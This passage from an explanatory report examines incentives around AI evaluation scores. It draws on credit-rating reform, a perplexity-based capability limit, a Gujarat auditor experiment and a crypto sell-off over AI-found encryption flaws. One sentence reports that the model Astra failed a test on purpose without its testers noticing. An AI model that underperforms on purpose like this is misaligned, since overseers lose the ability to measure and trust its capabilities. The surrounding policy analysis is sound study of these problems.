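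OpenAI had a similar result in September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws in real software, according to The Next Web (2026). The score was impressive, but it was also a sign that the model had crossed a threshold in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity risk "critical" and at first limited its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

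### Bitcoin and the unpublished result

In December 2026, prices moved sharply over an unpublished test result. On Wednesday 2 December, US agencies disclosed that American AI companies had discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Three agencies jointly said they saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

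That evening Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, told his followers to assume that two families of encryption were affected. He had attended a briefing on the findings. Bitcoin uses one of those families, elliptic-curve cryptography, to prove that a payment comes from the coins' owner.

| Time | Event | Price of one bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday evening, 2 December | Prince's posts | about $59,300 |
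| Thursday morning, 3 December | Selling continues | about $50,900 |
| Before the joint statement, 5 December | Low point of the week | about $41,400 |
| Saturday 5 December | Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI | from about $43,300 to $44,700, then back down |

The first two prices come from Torpey's *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning* (2026), and the low comes from 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026), a Chinese news report. The total value of all cryptocurrencies fell by about $200 billion in 24 hours.

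Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on the Saturday that each had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the weaknesses were not "an immediate threat to the public". They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government on what to disclose and when.

This case is unusually useful for separating the effect of a test result from that of a product launch, because no new model went on sale and no product's price changed, so neither can explain the fall. But traders were reacting to rumours about a result and to a government warning rather than to the result itself. Bitcoin had also been falling for months. Sabin (2026), in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again*, puts its loss since 4 September at more than 40%, which implies that it had already lost about a fifth of its value before Prince's posts.

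Borrowed money made the fall worse. In one 24-hour period, exchanges forcibly closed $4.48 billion of traders' positions, including $3.66 billion in bets on rising prices, 凤凰网 reported. Standard Chartered cut its year-end forecast for bitcoin from $100,000 to $60,000. Its analyst estimated that about two million bitcoins are in wallets that would be vulnerable if someone learned to work out a private key from a public one. Nobody has published evidence that AI can do this.

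Secrecy left traders with little to go on except the word of people who had been briefed or claimed to know. In July, by contrast, Anthropic described in detail how Mythos Preview had weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, explains that an attack like the one on HAWK is very easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the keys. Publishing the code for the December findings might have helped criminals.

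Withholding the methods was reasonable, but the silence before the statement did harm. Sabin worries that people will be less likely to believe the next warning, even if it is fully justified. A scare in October about flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, had also turned out to be exaggerated.

### Reasons to overstate and to understate

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argued in the New York Times that AI companies profit from such panics. Parekh (2026) retells her main example in *AI*. On Monday 30 November a false rumour spread that unreleased research had broken RSA, a common form of encryption. Anthropic stayed silent until it published the paper that evening. Meanwhile its chief executive called for more regulation of advanced AI, and its stock jumped.

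Parekh himself is inclined to disagree with her conclusion. One day's price rise is weak evidence, since it might reflect the call for regulation, the rumour or the market as a whole. Still, Anthropic had little financial reason to issue a quick denial.

Companies also have good reasons to make a model look less capable than it is:

| Audience | Reason to overstate ability or danger | Reason to understate it |
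|---|---|---|
| Customers | A stronger model is worth more | A frightening model puts off cautious buyers |
| Investors | A bigger market to come | Lawsuits and regulation lower the company's value |
| Governments | Defence contracts, and rules that small rivals can't afford | Fewer restrictions on sales |
| The company's own safety team | More staff and computing power | Crossing a danger line delays or limits the release |

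A developer can respond to these incentives without lying. It can run a coding benchmark at maximum effort, average many trials and put the result on its launch page, but run a test of biological danger once, with default settings, and stop when the model fails. Both results would be genuine, but the coding result would show the model near its best and the danger result might not. STREAM's rule that developers must say when they chose their danger thresholds would help only partly, because a developer could choose them before the test, say so truthfully, and still put too little effort into getting the model to reach them.

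Whether a developer wants a higher or lower score probably depends on how close the score is to the danger threshold. Well below the threshold, a higher score serves almost entirely as advertising, but just below it, one more point could cost the developer a large part of its sales. Bond issuers rated just above the boundary of investment grade have a similar reason to care about a one-step downgrade.

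### A score as a ceiling

OpenAI's leaders have proposed making such a line common to the whole industry. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

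perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that came next. If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is 1/0.25 = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity, so if ability had an upper limit, perplexity could not fall below some minimum.

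The measure is attractive because it takes little computation, doesn't saturate as quickly as an exam, and has improved smoothly for years as developers used more computing power. Testers can also calculate it on text that no model has seen.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

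A developer could easily make its model look weaker on perplexity by making it slightly less confident in every prediction, without changing which word it ranks first. If the typical probability it gave to the actual next word fell from 0.25 to 0.2, its perplexity would rise from 4 to 5. If the model always chose its top-ranked word, its answers would still be the same. A tester with enough access could detect the change and restore the confidence, but subtler methods would be harder to undo.

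Kaplan also objects that the limit would redirect research. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for completing tasks. The second stage can make a model much better at programming without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity would give developers a reason to shift spending from the first stage to the second. Their models could then keep getting more capable while their official perplexity scores stayed the same.

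Kaplan works for a competitor, and any developer would prefer a limit that constrains its rivals more than itself. His argument doesn't depend on his motives, though, since anyone can check the arithmetic. A limit based on tasks instead of text would avoid some of these problems, but it would give developers a reason to want their models to fail the test. Astra has shown that a model can fail on purpose without its testers noticing.

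## Which remedies weaken the loop?

In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried several remedies on the credit rating agencies at once. It told federal regulators to stop relying on ratings, required the agencies to disclose more and made them easier to sue. It also told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to study whether someone other than the borrower should choose the agency, but no such system followed. The best evidence on that idea comes from a field experiment with pollution auditors in India. For AI, many remedies have been proposed and a few states have recently passed laws, but there is almost no evidence yet on how well they work.

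### Taking ratings out of the rules

If no rule depends on a rating, a downgrade doesn't force anyone to sell, and a high rating is worth less to the borrower. Manns argued in *Downgrading Rating Agency Reform* (2013) that removing ratings from federal rules had done little so far, because investors still expected a rating on most new bonds and had no good substitute. The closest substitute, the price of insurance against default, changes with market sentiment, whereas a rating covers the long term.

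Later evidence is a little more encouraging. The Comptroller of the Currency, whose office had in 1936 banned banks from buying junk bonds, later took ratings out of the bank rules. *Credit ratings and management earnings forecasts* (2025) found that bond prices reacted more strongly to companies' own profit forecasts after the change, so investors had apparently begun to look beyond the rating.

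But US states regulate insurers, and ratings still affect how much capital an insurer must hold. A Columbia University study, described by the socialist news site WSWS (2026), conservatively estimates that ratings insurers obtain privately freed $4.5 billion of capital a year. Critics quoted in Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) blame the rapid growth of small agencies that help insurers comply on paper.

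Few rules mention AI scores so far, and leaving scores out of new laws is easier than removing them from old ones. But leaving them out wouldn't affect investors who choose to follow scores, as Zhipu's investors did.

Rating agencies now have to publish their methods, their rating changes and figures on how accurate their past ratings were. Manns thought this disclosure would expose the worst abuses, but there was no agreed definition of an accurate rating, so an agency could usually say that a rating had been right when it was issued.

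### Penalties for one kind of mistake

Congress also tried to make credit rating agencies liable for ratings that appear in the documents registering a bond for sale, as accountants are for the accounts they certify. The agencies responded by refusing to let anyone include their ratings. The rules required a rating in the documents for asset-backed securities, so the market for those securities froze. The SEC suspended the requirement, first for six months and then indefinitely. An AI evaluator facing heavy liability could likewise stop publishing its results.

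Under another change, which did take effect, investors suing a rating agency for fraud had to show only that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate a bond properly, and the SEC could impose penalties more easily. In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang compared corporate bond ratings from before and after July 2010. Holding other things constant, the odds of a junk rating rose by 19%, and the odds of a "false warning", a junk rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, rose by 84%.

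Investors also paid less attention to downgrades. The average fall in bond prices after a downgrade shrank from 1.02% before the Act to 0.65% after it, and the average fall in share prices shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%.

Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting themselves from lawsuits. An agency risks being sued if it gives a good rating to a company that fails, but nobody sues over a bad rating for a company that survives. If agencies lower ratings regardless of what their analysts find, investors learn less from a downgrade.

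False warnings are a crude measure, because most junk bonds don't default in any given year, and fewer default as the economy recovers. The weaker price reactions are better evidence. Dimitrov and colleagues also controlled for economic conditions, and found the largest effects in industries where Fitch had little business and Moody's and S&P had the most to lose. They studied only corporate bonds, though, not the mortgage securities that had caused the crisis. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2022), in *Regulation, asset complexity, and the informativeness of credit ratings*, found that the Act's effect depended on the asset's complexity.

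The reforms seem to have reduced one kind of rating shopping. According to *The Game Changer*, companies on the boundary between investment grade and junk became less likely to buy a third rating, typically from Fitch, to support a new bond. A third rating also had less effect on their borrowing costs.

AI evaluators could face the same one-sided penalties. If a law punished them only for missing a danger, they would have good reason to call every model dangerous, and people would soon ignore their warnings.

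### The plan to assign raters

Senator Al Franken proposed that an independent board choose the rating agency for each mortgage security or similar product. The board would at first choose by lottery or random assignment, and later favour agencies that had performed well. Borrowers could still pay for ratings, but they could no longer choose the most generous agency. The agencies opposed the plan, and Congress ordered a study instead. In December 2012 the SEC reported that further research was needed.

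Manns had his own doubts about it. A lottery guarantees work to bad agencies as well as good ones. Rewarding performance requires a measure of performance, and agencies would shape their methods to suit it or copy one another to be safe, which is Goodhart's law applied to the raters. Past performance can also mislead. A board choosing agencies in 2006 would have seen a good record on mortgage securities, because house prices hadn't yet fallen.

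### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, plants with a high potential to pollute must have an environmental audit every year. Each plant used to hire and pay its own auditor. A proper audit cost roughly 20,000 to 40,000 rupees ($430 to $850), but plant operators and auditors said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At that price, the auditor had probably skipped some measurements.

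For *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to test an alternative. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants, most of them in textiles, to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random and paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool. Technical staff from other institutions, mainly engineering colleges, repeated the measurements for 20% of visits, usually within days. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third 35,000.

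The table shows the results for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys. "Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat measurements just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Difference | 54 points | 25 points |

Under the old system, auditors often reported that a plant had narrowly passed when it had failed. The new system cut this false reporting by more than half but didn't eliminate it.

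Plants under the new system also polluted less. The researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits. Organic waste in the water, measured by the oxygen it uses up, averaged about 300 milligrams per litre under the old system and 150 under the new one. Particulates averaged more than 250 parts per million under the old system and less than 200 under the new one; the limit was 150. Plants apparently expected that accurate reports could lead the regulator to fine them or shut them down.

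Better audits and repeat measurements cost about $580 more per plant each year. Duflo and colleagues valued the reduction in pollution at about $7,275 per plant, based on pollution charges in China and Colombia. They called these figures tentative and couldn't rule out that the new system had no net benefit.

The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, where their pay came from and how their work was checked at the same time, so it can't show how much each change mattered. A separate part tested whether more government inspections would help. Inspectors visited some plants 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4 and issued more than twice as many citations, but pollution didn't fall significantly. The extra visits led to more warnings but no significant increase in the number of costly penalties.

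### What would carry over to AI?

Assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a pooled fund and repeating tests could all work for private AI tests and safety audits, where the developer now picks the evaluator. These remedies would add less to public rankings, because Artificial Analysis already decides which public models to test.

The three parts also work better together. Suppose an evaluator could win $1 million of repeat business by giving a generous result, and somebody repeats 20% of its tests. Cheating would pay unless the evaluator stood to lose more than $5 million each time a check exposed it. If the developer can't choose its next evaluator, most of the $1 million disappears and a much smaller penalty is enough to deter cheating.

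Repeating an AI test is in some ways easier than repeating a pollution reading, because a plant's emissions change from day to day, while a second evaluator can run the same version of a model with the same settings. But a second evaluator is harder to find. More certified auditors wanted to join Gujarat's new scheme than it had room for, whereas very few organisations can test a model for, for example, biological danger.

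A repeat test also can't show whether the model was trained for the questions. If it was, the repeat would show that the first evaluator had run the benchmark honestly, but both evaluators would report the same inflated score. The Gujarat regulator could also act on a bad audit. No regulator enforces a limit on ordinary coding scores, so any pressure on the developer would have to come from customers and investors.

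### Licensed verifiers and a common fund

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' claims about safety and security. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and developers would have to wait before starting the new job, and a non-profit body would supervise the auditors. The paper calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain business from the proposal.

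*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further on payment by proposing that the law make developers pay into a common fund, much as drug companies pay fees towards the government's review of their medicines. Licensed verifiers would bid for each job by submitting a test plan, and a committee would choose among the qualified ones. A developer could object to a verifier's conflict of interest or lack of expertise but couldn't pick a replacement. The fund would pay verifiers for completed stages of work, with nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults. Verifiers couldn't sell the developer advice on fixing those faults. The fund would also hold a reserve for repeat tests.

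This comes close to the Gujarat system, but most of the institutions it needs don't exist yet. A committee that favoured verifiers with good records would also face Manns's objection, because somebody would have to decide what counts as a good record.

The new laws are much more modest. California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets organisations earn an official designation as verifiers but doesn't require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have yearly independent audits of catastrophic risk. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments by licensed verifiers every six months. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, points out that developers would typically still choose and pay the verifier under such schemes, which keeps the issuer-pays model and adds a licence.

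Evaluators have also begun to write rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's operating conditions, by Stosz and colleagues (2025), bar anyone from evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This rule is easy to check, but it wouldn't stop an evaluator from depending on a developer's fees. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* quotes Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, as saying that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for licensed verifiers.

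### Should insurers do the checking?

Weil would replace the paid verifier with an insurer. Developers would have to carry liability insurance, which would cover harm their models caused. An insurer loses money on claims if it underestimates the risk and loses the customer if it overestimates it, so it has a direct reason to get the risk right, which a paid auditor lacks. Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers. The Institute for Law & AI adds in a blog post that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from making any one house fire-resistant, because fires spread.

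The proposal depends on courts holding developers responsible, since an insurer would otherwise have few claims to pay. Weil and Arnold (2025) criticised a California AI working group's draft report for suggesting that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs they cause, and argued that insurance probably won't work without liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* objects that insurers often can't see which models a customer uses or whether the customer's safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such things.

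Weil accepts that no insurer could cover a catastrophe on the scale of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. He suggests making all leading developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes, as US law does with nuclear reactor operators. He also suggests keeping public oversight of the most extreme risks.

Insurance would do nothing about exaggerated coding scores, because they rarely lead to insurance claims. It could also strengthen the loop. Weil expects insurers to set premiums partly from safety evaluations. If a better result on a public test cut a $50 million premium by 10%, the developer would have another reason to train for that test, since it would save $5 million.

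### What a new payer leaves alone

Any one remedy might remove only part of an inflated score. Suppose a model should score 60 points but scores 71 because training for the public test added 6 points, publishing the luckiest of many attempts added 3, and a lenient evaluator added 2.

| Measure | Score | What still inflates it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | Training, luck and leniency |
| Assign the evaluator and pay it from a common fund | 69 | Training and luck |
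| Count only a fresh test of the chosen version | 68 | Training and leniency |
| Use a perfectly held-out test | 65 | Luck and leniency |
| Halve the reward for a high score | 65.5 | About half of each |

The last row assumes that all three shrink in proportion to the reward, as padding does in Frankel and Kartik's equation. Luck might shrink less, because a developer can try again so easily. Still, reducing the reward is the only measure in the table that affects everything, including tricks nobody has noticed yet. It is also the hardest for an evaluator to carry out, because investors and customers decide what a score is worth.

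### Rules for leaderboards

Evaluators could adopt some narrower measures without waiting for a law. No published study appears to have tested whether any of them affects what AI developers do.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended publishing the score of every version a developer tests. Readers who know that a model was the best of 27 can discount its score. But developers may then test less on Arena and more in private, where nobody can count the attempts.

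A fresh test would remove the luck more directly. Suppose the best of 27 identical versions scores 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and then receives 2,000 more. If Arena pools the votes, the score is still about 8 points too high. If it discards the first 3,000, the expected error is zero, though the score becomes slightly less precise. Neither rule removes a lead that comes from a style voters like.

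Developers could also register their tests in advance, as drug companies register clinical trials. They would list the benchmarks, the settings and the number of attempts, and then publish every result. If two equally good models are compared on 20 tests, each will win about ten by chance. Without registration, a developer could publish only its wins and seem to be ahead on every test.

But a drug trial takes years and involves hospitals, while a developer can run a benchmark overnight, look at the result and register the test the next morning. The rule would work best for held-out tests, where the evaluator must run every attempt and can count them. The rule also wouldn't stop developers from training for every test on their list.

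Reporting ranges instead of ranks would reduce the reward for a tiny lead. In November 2026, the first-place model on Arena led the second by 11 points. If each rating rested on 3,000 votes, the margin of error on that gap would be about 17 points, so the two should be reported as tied. In Chen and colleagues' game, a smaller prize for overtaking a neighbour also makes an endless race less likely.

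However, readers can ignore the range. Arena already publishes one, but Kalshi's contracts on named models still pay out on whichever model has the highest score. Sorting models into broad groups would hide the ranking better, but it would create a new boundary like the one between investment-grade and junk bonds.

Finally, an evaluator could change its index only on dates announced well in advance, as many stock indices do. People would then have less reason to suspect it of timing a revision to help a customer. Researchers could also more easily separate the effect of a new score from that of a new model.

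The evaluator should announce the date of each revision but keep any new private questions secret, or developers would train for them. It would also need to correct mistakes between those dates, and might be tempted to call an awkward change a correction. A quarterly calendar would have allowed Artificial Analysis fewer than half of the revisions it made in 2026.

Moonshot released K3.1 Pro four days before the October revision and briefly held fourth place. If revision dates were published, developers could time releases this way on purpose, but investors would at least know that new tests were due within the week.
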